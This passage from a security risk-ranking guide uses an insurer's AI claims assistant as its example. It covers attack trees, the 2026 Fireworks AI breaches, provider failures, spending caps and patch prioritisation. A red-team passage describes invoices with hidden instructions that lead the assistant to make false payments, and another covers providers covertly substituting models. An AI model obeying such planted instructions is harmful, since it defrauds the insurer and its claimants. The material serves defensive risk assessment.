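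None of these experiments measured whether a tree helps a team find more attacks. Schiele and Gadyatskaya cite an experiment by Opdahl and Sindre that comes closer. It compared attack trees with misuse cases, which describe attacks as unwanted ways of using a system, and the trees were more effective. Karpati and colleagues later got similar results with people working in industry.

Teams can also reuse trees others have drawn. Schneier recommended building a library of them, so that someone who uses PGP in a larger system can add the existing PGP tree as a branch. *SynAT* (2026) describes software that builds trees from online discussions about security. Analysts working with Huawei's collection of known attacks reviewed 121 of these trees and rejected 19, of which 13 described attacks already in the collection and six were hard to understand. The high acceptance rate suggests that software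 can draft useful trees, but it doesn't show how many attacks the software missed.

Schneier's remedy for missing attacks was to give the tree to somebody else, ask what to add, and repeat this over several months if necessary. A colleague who checked the insurer's tree against the list of twelve threats would notice that it has no branch for threat 6, a malicious gateway update that copies the keys. Adding that branch at the team's middle estimate of 2.9% raises the total from 11.5% to 14.1%.

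## Ranking threats that lie with a provider

The insurer's tree includes a 4% chance that a thief takes a key from a provider, but the team has no good way to check that figure. The team can estimate the harm from a break-in at the inference provider, because it knows the old key opens the claims of 150,000 people, but it can't see how the provider's staff log in, which of them can read customers' files, or how many attacks they stopped last year. Even a breach may not reveal much of this. According to David, Fireworks AI had still not explained by mid-November 2026 how attackers first got its internal credentials.

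### Four ways to put a provider in a tree

The simplest treatment is to assume that the provider is safe and leave it out. Without the 4% leaf, the insurer's tree gives a total of 10.5% instead of 14.1%. Leaving out a provider is reasonable if it holds nothing an attacker could use. Doing so for every provider would hide many threats, since five of the insurer's twelve start at an outside company.

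A team can instead add a single leaf called "provider compromised", as the insurer did. This counts the danger but hides what the intruder would get, because stealing a key, copying medical reports and altering a summary all become one event with one likelihood. It also makes it look as if the insurer can reduce the risk only by changing providers.

The third treatment expands that leaf using the provider's own disclosures. The team reads security notices, audit reports and documentation, then draws a branch for each way an attacker could get in, such as stolen staff credentials or a break-in at a rented cloud. This helps the team decide what to ask the provider, but the insurer has no figures for the new leaves. If it replaces one 4% leaf with two and guesses 4% for each, the branch rises to 7.8% only because the tree is more detailed. A provider that describes its problems frankly then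 looks more dangerous than one that publishes nothing. The team can avoid this by setting the total first and dividing it among the leaves.

Disclosures also leave out routes that nobody has thought of yet. OpenAI reported that a break-in at Mixpanel, which supplied web analytics for its API site, exposed limited data about some API users. The intruder did not get prompts, passwords or keys. A customer drawing a tree for OpenAI's API would probably not have included an analytics company.

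The fourth treatment splits the provider into branches by what it holds: keys, data, model weights and control of the replies. The insurer can fill in these branches from its provider table. Each branch leads to a different harm, and the insurer can change several branches itself, for example by cancelling a key.

Splitting a provider break-in into separate threats can hide the fact that one intruder may take everything. Suppose there is a 6% chance of a break-in, after which the intruder has a 20% chance of taking the keys and a 20% chance of taking the data. Each loss then has a 1.2% chance of happening. Treating the losses as independent puts the chance of both at about 0.014%. Accounting for the shared break-in gives 6% × 20% × 20%, or 0.24%, which is 17 times as high. The chance would be higher if the same login opened both.

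The insurer therefore combines the second and fourth treatments. It puts a single break-in step at the top of the branch and lists the provider's holdings below it, each marked with the chance that an intruder would reach it.

### The Fireworks AI breaches

The two break-ins at Fireworks in October 2026 are a good test of this structure because three of the company's customers have described what happened to them.

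On October 6, Fireworks found someone misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had reached settings, including API keys, that some customers stored for evaluation jobs. According to David, Fireworks reported at first that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

The second break-in came through a supplier, a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Attackers hit the supplier on October 23. The next day they used that access to reach the machines and run their own program, which exposed more customer data (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). 杨 reports that Fireworks detected this intrusion the same day and saw no successful attacks on its customer-facing systems after October 25. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its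 Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that an unnamed source told Bloomberg the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data.

Fireworks published more details on November 9. The first intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, secrets, datasets and unfinished model weights. Fireworks linked the activity to a criminal group that sells stolen access to models. A customer that built its tree from the October notice would have left out the datasets and the rented cloud.

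Uber had set up a cloud storage area for Fireworks, an inference provider. On October 7 somebody used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data there. Uber's alerts never went off, possibly because the requests looked like Fireworks' ordinary work. Fireworks told Uber on October 9, and Uber then cut the connection. Uber's notices to three US states list 7,870 people, according to *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026). Uber also notified people in California and Illinois without giving a number, so the total is probably higher. It is still unclear why Fireworks had access to driving licences.

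**Cursor** had given Fireworks a key to a read-only store of records from coding agents. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes what the attacker did with it:

1. The attacker copied records, most of them from 2025. A small number contained credentials that nobody had removed.
2. Those credentials opened some of the outside software services that Cursor uses. There the attacker found archived source code, customer support data and more credentials.
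3. On October 29, the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to put tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace.
4. Cursor removed them after about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users may have received one.

Fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had API credentials exposed. The original key gave only read access to a data store, yet the attack ended with malicious software being offered to Cursor's users. A team that marks a provider's access as "read-only" should therefore also check whether the data contains passwords or keys.

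**Notion**, which makes workplace software, used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to classify chats for a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Fireworks contacted Notion on November 2 about a small dataset, which Notion believed contained only synthetic test data. Notion cut the connection the next day. On November 6, Fireworks warned that an intruder might have reached customer data, and on November 8 it confirmed which data was affected. Notion found chat transcripts in that data and estimates that the incident affected fewer than 1% of workspaces. The transcripts were not labelled with a user or workspace, but any client names or passwords typed into the chats would still have been exposed. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reported on November 17 that the exposed data also included third-party API keys.

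Fireworks had promised Notion in a contract that it would keep no data. During the investigation, Notion learned that Fireworks had kept data from the services Notion used, according to KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026). Fireworks maintains that its inference service keeps no data by default and was unaffected by the breach. Both accounts could be true if Notion's classification jobs ran through a feature that has to store data, such as Fireworks' Batch API, but this is a guess.

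The timing of the three cases is consistent, and all three companies blame Fireworks. But David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

### The insurer's tree after October

The insurer's inference provider resembles Fireworks in the ways that matter here. It keeps training examples, holds a key to the customer's storage and rents its machines from a cloud. The team draws a new tree for the goal of reading claims through that provider:

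- **Outsider reads claims through the inference provider (SAND): 2.1%**
  - Intruder breaks into the provider or a cloud it rents: 6%
  - Intruder then reaches claims (OR): 35%
    - Uses the old key to copy the document store: 20%
    - Copies the training examples: 10%
    - Copies prompts that the provider should not have kept: 10%

The 6% is roughly the middle of the team's earlier range of 2% to 20% for a break-in at a supplier, and the 20% is the middle of its range for the old key. Both 10% figures are guesses. The team added the last leaf because of Notion's experience. Before October, the team would have relied on the provider's promise and left it out.

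The October breaches don't justify raising the lower figures much. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers and described the number affected as limited, so most customers may have lost nothing important. Uber, Cursor and Notion drew attention because they did lose something. The figures also assume that reaching one kind of data doesn't make it easier to reach another. If an intruder who found the prompts or examples always found the key too, the total would be only 1.2%.

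| Change | Likelihood in one year |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.1% |
| The insurer cancels the old key | 1.1% |
| The provider deletes the training examples | 1.7% |
| Both of these | 0.6% |
| A break-in at the provider becomes half as likely | 1.1% |

Cancelling one key lowers the likelihood about as much as finding a provider that is twice as hard to break into. It also removes the largest possible loss, the whole document store. The insurer can do this without knowing whether the chance of a break-in is really 6%, because cancelling the key cuts the likelihood by the same proportion whatever that chance is.

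The tree for stolen model access needs a smaller change. Its leaf for a key stolen from a provider mainly concerns the monitoring company, which holds the key for the managed endpoint. Braintrust, another monitoring company, confirmed that its May breach had affected at least one customer, and three other customers reported suspicious jumps in their use of AI providers, according to SecurityWeek. The team renames the leaf after the monitoring company to show whose key to replace.

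### When two providers fail together

Many organisations keep a second provider in case the first fails. How much this helps depends on what the two providers share. Suppose each has a 5% chance of a serious failure in a year.

1. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 5% × 5% = 0.25%.
2. Now suppose that both rent machines from the same cloud, and that this cloud accounts for 2 of each provider's 5 percentage points.
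3. Each provider then has about a 3% chance of failing for reasons of its own, so the chance that both do so is 3% × 3% = 0.09%.
4. Adding the 2% chance that the cloud takes both down gives about 2.1%.

The shared cloud makes a double failure more than eight times as likely. Reliability engineers call this kind of calculation a beta-factor model, where beta is the share of failures with a common cause, here 40%. Making the providers themselves more reliable would hardly help, because even if each had only a 1% chance of failing by itself, the chance of a double failure would still be 2.0%.

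The real difference is larger, because a backup is useless only if both providers are down at the same time. Two independent one-day outages in the same year have only about a 0.5% chance of overlapping. The chance of both providers being down at once is then about 1 in 73,000 a year, compared with 1 in 50 for an outage at the shared cloud, which stops both.

On October 20, 2025, a fault in AWS's northern Virginia region disrupted banks, messaging services and many other businesses. AWS traced it to two automated programs that interfered with each other and left an empty address record for one of its databases. Other AWS services depended on that database, and full recovery took more than 14 hours. Some customers in other regions were also affected because certain worldwide AWS functions relied on Virginia. Renting in two regions of one cloud therefore gives less independence than it appears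 to.

A month later, on November 18, an outage at Cloudflare stopped many people from using either ChatGPT or Claude. The two services have different makers and models, but both sent traffic through Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare blamed a database change that doubled the size of a file used to identify bots, and the larger file crashed its software. A customer who compared only their makers would have considered each service a sound backup for the other.

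The insurer has the same weakness. Its gateway can switch to the inference provider when the managed endpoint fails, but the gateway, the web application and the document store all run in the same cloud as the endpoint. If that cloud goes down, or an attacker disables the account (threat 12), the gateway fails too and can't switch providers. A third model provider would add cost and another holder of claims data without reducing this risk.

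Attackers can also be a common cause of break-ins at providers that share no suppliers. Read and McCarthy found no single flaw or dependency behind the October attacks on developer platforms, but the platforms stored the same kind of valuable keys and faced the same market for stolen model access. A team that multiplies the yearly chances of a break-in at two such platforms will probably underestimate the chance that both lose the team's keys in the same year.

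### A different model behind the same name

A provider controls which model answers a request, and the customer usually sees only the text that comes back. To save money, the provider could use a smaller model or a compressed version of the one it advertises. It could also change the model's software or settings without meaning to deceive anyone. For the insurer, any of these changes could make claim summaries less accurate after the team has finished testing them.

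*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for whether a provider is running the genuine model. The customer sends the same prompts many times to the provider and to a copy of the model known to be genuine. The test then compares the similarity of replies within each source with the similarity between the two sources. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the provider is probably not running the same model in the same way.

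In one study, the best test for altered models caught a typical alteration 77% of the time, using about ten replies per prompt. The researchers then ran it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Compression, watermarking and faulty software can all change the replies, so this doesn't prove that 11 companies cheated.

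A dishonest provider could make a substituted model harder to detect by using it for only some requests, or by recognising test prompts and answering those with the advertised model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined such tactics in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and found that tests based only on text often fail against them. Checking the probabilities the model assigns to each word works better, but many APIs don't return them. The paper also discusses using confidential computing to prove which model is running.

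The insurer could run this test on its summary model if the provider gave it a copy of the fine-tuned weights. It has no genuine copy of the managed endpoint's model to compare with. It can save that model's replies to a fixed set of prompts and rerun the prompts every week, which would reveal a later change but not a substitution made before the first test. The team groups accidental changes with its accuracy checks and keeps deliberate tampering under threat 10.

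### Loss of access by government order

A provider can also stop serving a model because a government tells it to. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back 19 days later. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

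The insurer's list has no row for this event because no attacker is involved. The event would still stop the claims assistant, so the team adds it to its tree for stopping the service. One case in one year is too little to estimate the likelihood precisely. The duration is more informative, since 19 days is far longer than a typical cloud outage and customers could do nothing to shorten it.

An order of this kind is another common cause. A company that buys one model through two clouds is protected if one cloud fails, but an order against the model's maker would probably affect both. A model from another maker is a better backup, though two American makers could still face the same rule. An open-weight model that the insurer has already downloaded would be harder to take away. The insurer would still need machines to run it on and staff who had already tested it on real claims.

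### Audit reports, questionnaires and ratings

The team can collect evidence to improve its 6% estimate for a break-in at the provider. Most providers offer an audit report, commonly a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on the provider's security controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls as of one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

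A report of this kind is better evidence than the provider's own assurances, but the provider decides which systems the auditor examines, and the report can leave out the clouds the provider rents. The insurer should therefore check whether the report covers development machines as well as the main service, since attackers entered Fireworks through development machines in the second breach. It should also read the list of controls the auditor assumed customers would carry out, because customers are often responsible for cancelling old keys.

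Security questionnaires ask the provider to describe its own controls. The best evidence that the answers predict incidents comes from insurance. For *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' questionnaire answers with their cyberattack claims. Companies that automatically applied secure settings to their systems were about six times less likely to have had an incident, while those that required a second login step everywhere were only 1.4 times less likely.

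Some questions are therefore much more useful than others, though a correlation can't show that the control itself prevented the attacks. The result also may not apply to provider questionnaires, because a company that gives its insurer a false answer risks losing its cover, while a provider that gives a possible customer one may gain a sale.

Outside companies can rate a provider's security without its cooperation by scanning its internet addresses for outdated software, faulty settings and signs of infection. Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, tested this approach with 258 measurements of this kind and more than 1,000 reported incidents from 2013 and 2014. Their program flagged 90% of the organisations that suffered an incident and 10% of those that didn't.

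Most providers have no breach in a given year, so even an accurate program can flag mostly providers that won't have one. If 50 of 1,000 providers will have a breach, the program would flag 45 of them, along with 95 of the other 950. That means 45 of the 140 flagged providers (32%) would have a breach, compared with five of the 860 it didn't flag (0.6%).

If the program still worked that well, a bad rating would raise the insurer's estimate from 5% to 32%, and a good one would lower it to 0.6%. Ratings are probably less informative than that now. The incidents are more than ten years old, and a scan from outside can't detect a stolen staff login or a forgotten key, which are the routes that mattered in October. A cloud company's rating may also partly measure its customers' mistakes, because they use its addresses. The insurer could reasonably raise its estimate after a bad rating and leave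 it almost unchanged after a good one.

The insurer can gather some evidence of its own by planting a decoy among the training examples. The decoy is an invented claim containing a key that opens nothing and sends an alert when somebody tries it. An alert would almost certainly mean that the examples had leaked, but the lack of one would be weak evidence that they hadn't, because an intruder may copy the files and never try the key.

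### Contracts and supervision

A contract can require the provider to delete data, report breaches quickly and name its own suppliers. The customer can enforce these terms, but as Notion discovered, a written promise not to keep data doesn't stop the provider from keeping it. Prompt notice is especially important because, as KIberblick points out, a European company has 72 hours after learning of a personal data leak to decide whether it must notify the data protection authority and, if so, to notify it. Notion needed six days after the first warning to learn from Fireworks which customer data the intruder had reached.

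Small customers rarely have the bargaining power to inspect a large provider, but EU law gives financial companies some help. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks and most insurers. It requires an insurer to keep a register of its technology contracts and to consider whether it relies too heavily on one supplier. For services that support important functions, the contract must give the insurer and its regulator the right to inspect the provider, and the insurer must have a plan for leaving.

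The insurer can build much of that register from its provider table. It should also decide early whether the claims assistant supports an important function, because that determines whether the stricter contract rules apply. Even with a right to inspect, an insurer whose auditors visit once a year would learn little about how the provider separates its data from that of thousands of other customers.

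DORA also lets EU authorities supervise the providers on which the financial sector depends most. The authorities can demand information, inspect providers, make recommendations, and fine a provider that refuses to cooperate with their requests. The first list of these critical providers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. It included no company whose main business is making AI models or running them for others.

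The UK has a similar regime. Since January 2025, the Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Designated suppliers must test their ability to withstand disruption and must report major incidents to regulators and affected customers. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not having designated any suppliers yet.

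Supervision of this kind mainly addresses the failure of a large cloud, where the insurer's own checks would achieve least. It gives the insurer little help with the inference provider and the monitoring company, for which its likelihood estimates are weakest. Both companies are too small to threaten a country's financial system, but together they can expose every claim the insurer has.

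## Deciding what to fix first and when to rank again

In deciding what to fix first, a security team should consider the cost of each fix as well as the size of the threat. Threat 3 is at the top of the insurer's list and should be fixed first, because cancelling the inference provider's old key takes minutes. The next choice is harder because the larger threat is more expensive to fix. In the simulation, an attacker disabling the cloud account (threat 12) cost $30,000 in an average year, and a stolen endpoint key (threat 1) cost $24,000. A standby copy of the whole assistant at a second cloud might prevent most of the loss from threat 12 but cost $60,000 a year, while several ways of protecting the endpoint key cost a few thousand. The team should protect the endpoint key next, unless losing the cloud account could bankrupt the insurer.

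### Risk removed for each dollar

In the attack tree, the chance that an outsider uses the insurer's paid model access is 11.5% a year. At $150,000 for a thirty-hour theft, the expected loss is about $17,300 a year. This is less than the simulation's $24,000, mainly because the tree's likelihood is lower. Adding the malicious gateway update would raise the expected loss to about $21,200, but the fixes below would stay in the same order.

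- Scanning the company's code for keys every day might cut the chance of a leak there from 5% to 1%. The chance that all three routes fail rises to 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.99 = 92.2%, so the likelihood falls to 7.8% and the expected loss to about $11,700.
- A spending limit that stops the theft at $10,000 leaves the likelihood at 11.5% but cuts the expected loss to about $1,200.
- Accepting the key only from the gateway's address cuts the likelihood to 3.9% and the expected loss to about $5,800.

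The team guesses what each fix would cost. The spending limit takes little work to set up, but the claims assistant stops whenever the limit is reached, which a thief or a storm that brings in thousands of claims could cause. If each stoppage costs $20,000 and the yearly chance of one is 16.5%, stoppages add an expected $3,300 a year to the cost of the limit.

| Fix | Loss that remains each year | Saved each year | Cost each year | Saved per dollar |
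|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan code for keys | $11,700 | $5,600 | $4,000 | $1.40 |
| Limit spending to $10,000 | $1,200 | $16,100 | $4,300 | $3.70 |
| Accept the key only from the gateway | $5,800 | $11,500 | $2,000 | $5.80 |

The address restriction saves the most per dollar spent, so a team with little money should start with it. A team that can afford any of the three but has time for only one should choose the spending limit, which saves $11,800 a year after costs, compared with $9,500 for the restriction.

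The savings from the fixes can't simply be added together, because each fix leaves less for the next one to prevent. With the restriction in place, the spending limit would save another $5,400 a year and cost about $2,800, so it is still worthwhile. Scanning would save only about $560 and cost $4,000. The team might scan anyway, since a scan can also find keys to the document store, but it should then count the savings from finding those keys too.

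These calculations need costs in money or staff time. Nagaraja and Bahsi's cost levels can't be used as divisors because they only rank the defences by cost. Human approval, at level 4, may cost 50 times as much as separating instructions from data, at level 1, rather than four times as much.

### Do cloud budgets stop calls?

The $1,200 figure assumes that the limit stops the thief. Many cloud budgets only send a warning, and often a late one.

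On Microsoft's Azure, a budget sends notifications but doesn't stop usage. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial*, cost data usually arrives within 8 to 24 hours, Azure checks budgets against it every 24 hours, and the email normally follows within an hour. In the worst case, the warning comes about two days after the theft begins. At $5,000 an hour, the thief could have spent $245,000 by then. A customer can have the budget start a script that shuts something down, but the script would act on the same delayed data. Pravallika KV (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer in May that pay-as-you-go accounts have no hard stop, which comes only with free trials and certain other offers.

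AWS updates budget information up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs can pass the threshold before it notifies anyone. A thief could spend $40,000 to $60,000 between two updates. A budget can also trigger an action, such as applying a policy that withdraws permissions, automatically or after somebody approves it, according to AWS's *Configuring budget actions*. An automatic action could end a theft overnight, but too late to keep the bill to $10,000.

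A newer AWS product, Bedrock Gateway, works faster. It lets a company set a dollar budget for each user and group, and enforces it before a request reaches the model, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能* (2026). A limit in any gateway protects only the traffic that goes through it, so the insurer should check whether its key still works for requests sent straight to the endpoint.

Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that a spend cap pauses new requests to a service, such as the Gemini API, once estimated costs pass the monthly limit. Requests already running still finish, and the customer pays for any spending above the cap, so Google Cloud suggests setting it slightly below the most the customer is willing to spend. If an administrator lifts the cap to get the service running again, the cap won't trigger again that month unless somebody raises the amount.

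Each cap covers one service in one project, so it would not stop a thief who enables a different model service, as thieves did in several of Mandiant's cases. A company that relies on caps also has to prevent people from enabling models elsewhere in its account.

A cap also makes it easier to stop the claims assistant (threat 11), because an attacker only needs to send enough expensive requests to reach the limit. Separate limits for each broker and for the web application would keep one abusive user from blocking everyone else.

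### Limiting the harm from a provider's failure

The insurer can't repair a provider's security, but it decides what the provider holds and how fast it can cut the connection.

| Control | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow keys that open only what the provider needs | Lower for the worst outcomes | Lower |
| Keys that work only from listed addresses | Lower | Unchanged |
| Less data sent | Unchanged | Lower |
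| Shorter retention | Unchanged | Lower |
| Rehearsed disconnection | Unchanged | Lower |

Narrowing a key's access can lower either the impact or the likelihood of a threat, depending on how the team words the threat. If the inference provider's key opened only one folder of selected claims, an intruder with that key could still read claims, but far fewer, so the impact would fall. If the threat is instead "an intruder copies the whole document store", the likelihood would fall, because the intruder would need another key. The team should count the benefit under impact or likelihood, not both.

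Address restrictions work best against a thief who uses a stolen key elsewhere, and do little against an intruder who sends requests from the provider's machines. The insurer therefore shouldn't assume that restricting the inference provider's key will stop nine in ten thieves, as it did for the endpoint's key.

One simple way to send less data is to remove bank details and names from old claims before fine-tuning, since a model can learn to write summaries without them.

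The monitoring company keeps prompts for 90 days, which exposes about 6,000 people. If conversations arrive evenly and each person has only one, keeping prompts for seven days would expose about 470 people and move the threat down one impact band. An intruder who stayed for a month would also collect the prompts that arrived in that time, exposing about 2,500 people in total.

Rehearsing a disconnection from a provider helps a team stop an attack sooner. The team cancels the provider's keys on a quiet morning, switches to the backup, and times how long the assistant takes to work again. If thieves run up $5,000 an hour in charges, cutting them off in half an hour instead of six hours saves $27,500. Rehearsals also reveal serious problems, such as a key that only one employee can cancel, or an old program that stops working because it depended on the same key without anyone knowing.

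### Ranking newly published flaws

Researchers keep publishing flaws in gateways, model servers and other software between full reviews, and each flaw gets a public identifier called a CVE number. The insurer has to patch its own gateway, while a company that rents machines also has to patch its model server, the program that runs its model.

Attackers use only a small share of these flaws, but sometimes very quickly. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. For 23% of them, there was evidence of attacks on or before the day the CVE appeared. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

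The median could have fallen even if attackers hadn't become faster. The number of published flaws grew by 45% in six months, so more of the flaws available to attackers were new. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same as Garrity's figures for 2024 and 2025.

Other counts look much worse because they cover different flaws. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* followed 52 prominent flaws and found that attackers had working exploits for half of them before disclosure. Organisations fixed 88% of the 52 more slowly than attackers exploited them. Tenable, another security company, found a median of three days between a CVE's publication and a working exploit, but it counted only flaws with a published exploit.

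Breaches often begin with a flaw that wasn't patched in time. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that 31% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report began with an exploited flaw, more than with any other method, and that the median time to patch grew by 11 days.

#### Known-exploited lists

A known-exploited list records flaws that attackers have already used. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps the best-known one. A flaw's presence on the list is strong evidence that it matters, but its absence means little. VulnCheck runs vulnerable machines as decoys, where attackers exploited 61 of the half-year's 495 flaws. Only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list.

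The gap affects AI software. Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products, including gateways and agents. Attackers used two flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, to break in and steal credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. CISA had listed neither flaw. VulnCheck has an interest in showing that its list is more complete, but the insurer can check both lists for free.

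#### EPSS

EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days and gives a percentile showing how that chance compares with other flaws. In an example from GitHub (2024), a flaw has a 90.5% chance of exploitation and ranks above 95% of other flaws. The percentile can be misleading on its own. Attackers ignore most flaws, so one that ranks above nearly all the others may still have a low chance of exploitation.

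EPSS learns from past attacks and from signs such as published exploit code. Version 5, released on June 15, 2026, covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* measures how well the model ranks exploited flaws above the rest, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. Version 5 scored 0.633, against 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Empirical Security helped create EPSS and sells support for it. The company also notes that fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would mean fixing over half of all published flaws, most of which attackers never use.

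An EPSS score of 5% means a 5% chance that the flaw will be exploited against someone, not necessarily the insurer. The insurer can therefore use the score to decide which of two gateway flaws to patch first, but not as the probability for a leaf in its own attack tree.

#### SSVC

CERT/CC produced the first version of SSVC in 2019 as an alternative to CVSS. In June 2026 CISA built its patching rules for US civilian agencies on it, according to runZero. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) asks four questions:

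1. Can the public reach the vulnerable system?
2. Is the flaw on CISA's known-exploited list?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every CVE, so an organisation has to answer only the first. An agency has three days to fix an exploited flaw in an exposed system if the attacker could gain total control. It has two weeks if control would be partial and the attack can't be automated, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Agencies have longer to fix flaws that nobody is exploiting yet and flaws in systems that the public can't reach.

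SSVC has no accuracy score like the one for EPSS, because it recommends an action instead of making a prediction. Its questions also leave out what the system holds. Suppose a published flaw lets an attacker skip the login to the insurer's gateway. The gateway isn't exposed, so CISA's rules would allow extra time, just as they would for a program that stores nothing important. But the gateway holds the keys to both model services, so the insurer patches it within three days.

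Patching doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. When an attacker could have gained total control, CISA requires agencies to look for signs of a break-in. According to Inside Privacy, CISA's guidance recommends saving the contents of memory within 24 hours of a listing, before they disappear. The insurer would also replace every key in the gateway.

All three methods rank only flaws with CVE numbers, so a team using only these methods would have left the inference provider's old key in place.

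### When to rank again

A yearly review is too slow for a system whose parts change every few weeks. The insurer keeps a short list of events and, when one occurs, redoes only the affected part of the ranking.

| Event | What the team redoes |
|---|---|
| The assistant gets a new tool | Lists what hidden instructions could make it do, and raises the impact of threat 4 if necessary |
| The assistant reads a new data source | Marks text from outsiders on the diagram and estimates threats 4 and 5 again |
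| The model changes | Repeats the prompt injection tests and checks who keeps the prompts |
| A supplier joins, leaves or changes its own suppliers | Updates the provider table, cancels old keys and looks for shared clouds |
| The gateway becomes reachable from the internet | Recalculates the tree for stolen access and shortens patching deadlines |
| A provider reports a breach | Cancels the keys it held, then estimates what the intruder could have reached |

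Some of these events change the figures a lot. If the gateway is known to be exposed, and the chance that it has no login is still 30%, the likelihood of stolen model access rises from 11.5% to 36%. A missing login is then a more likely route than the other two combined.

A breach notice from the inference provider has an even larger effect. It confirms a break-in that previously had an estimated 6% chance, so the chance that an intruder has reached claims rises from 2.1% to the 35% shown on the lower part of the tree, or to 19% if the insurer has already cancelled the old key. The team should act on the first notice and update the estimate with each new one, since Fireworks' account of what its intruder had reached grew in the month after its first notice.

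### Testing the ranking

A red-team exercise is an attack that an organisation arranges on its own systems. The insurer's team writes down what it expects before the exercise begins, because almost any result can seem obvious afterwards. The insurer usually needs a provider's permission to attack the provider's machines, but it can test its own assistant and check what its own keys give access to.

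Suppose testers submit 40 invoices with hidden instructions and six lead to a false payment, a success rate of 15%. The test can't measure how often criminals will try, so the team guesses about three attempts a year. The chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. That is above the 2% to 30% range the team gave threat 4, so the threat moves up one likelihood band and ties with the four threats that were just above it.

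If none of the 40 invoices had worked, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 7%, which would mean a 20% chance of a false payment in a year. That is inside the original range, so the threat would keep its rank. Even this estimate is optimistic if all 40 invoices used similar wording, because a criminal may try different wording.

The team should test its defences in the same way. It can set a $20 limit on a spare project, run calls until they stop, and measure the delay. If calls continue for 40 minutes after the limit is reached, a thief spending $5,000 an hour would exceed it by about $3,300. To hold losses to $10,000, the team should therefore set the limit at about $6,700.

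Incidents at other companies can serve as tests. To replay the October theft that Wiz traced, a tester uses the endpoint's key from an unfamiliar address, makes a few dozen calls a day for four days, and then sends a burst of traffic. The $150,000 estimate assumes somebody stops the heavy use within thirty hours. If the insurer's staff needed sixty, the expected loss would double to about $34,600 a year, and threat 1 would move ahead of threat 12.

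The team can also use the diagram to trace incidents that became public after it finished its list. If an incident matches no row, the list is missing a threat, and the team adds it at once. An incident that matches a low-ranked row is weaker evidence that the list needs to change, because a single breach elsewhere shows that an attack is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens. Several such incidents in a few months would justify a new estimate.
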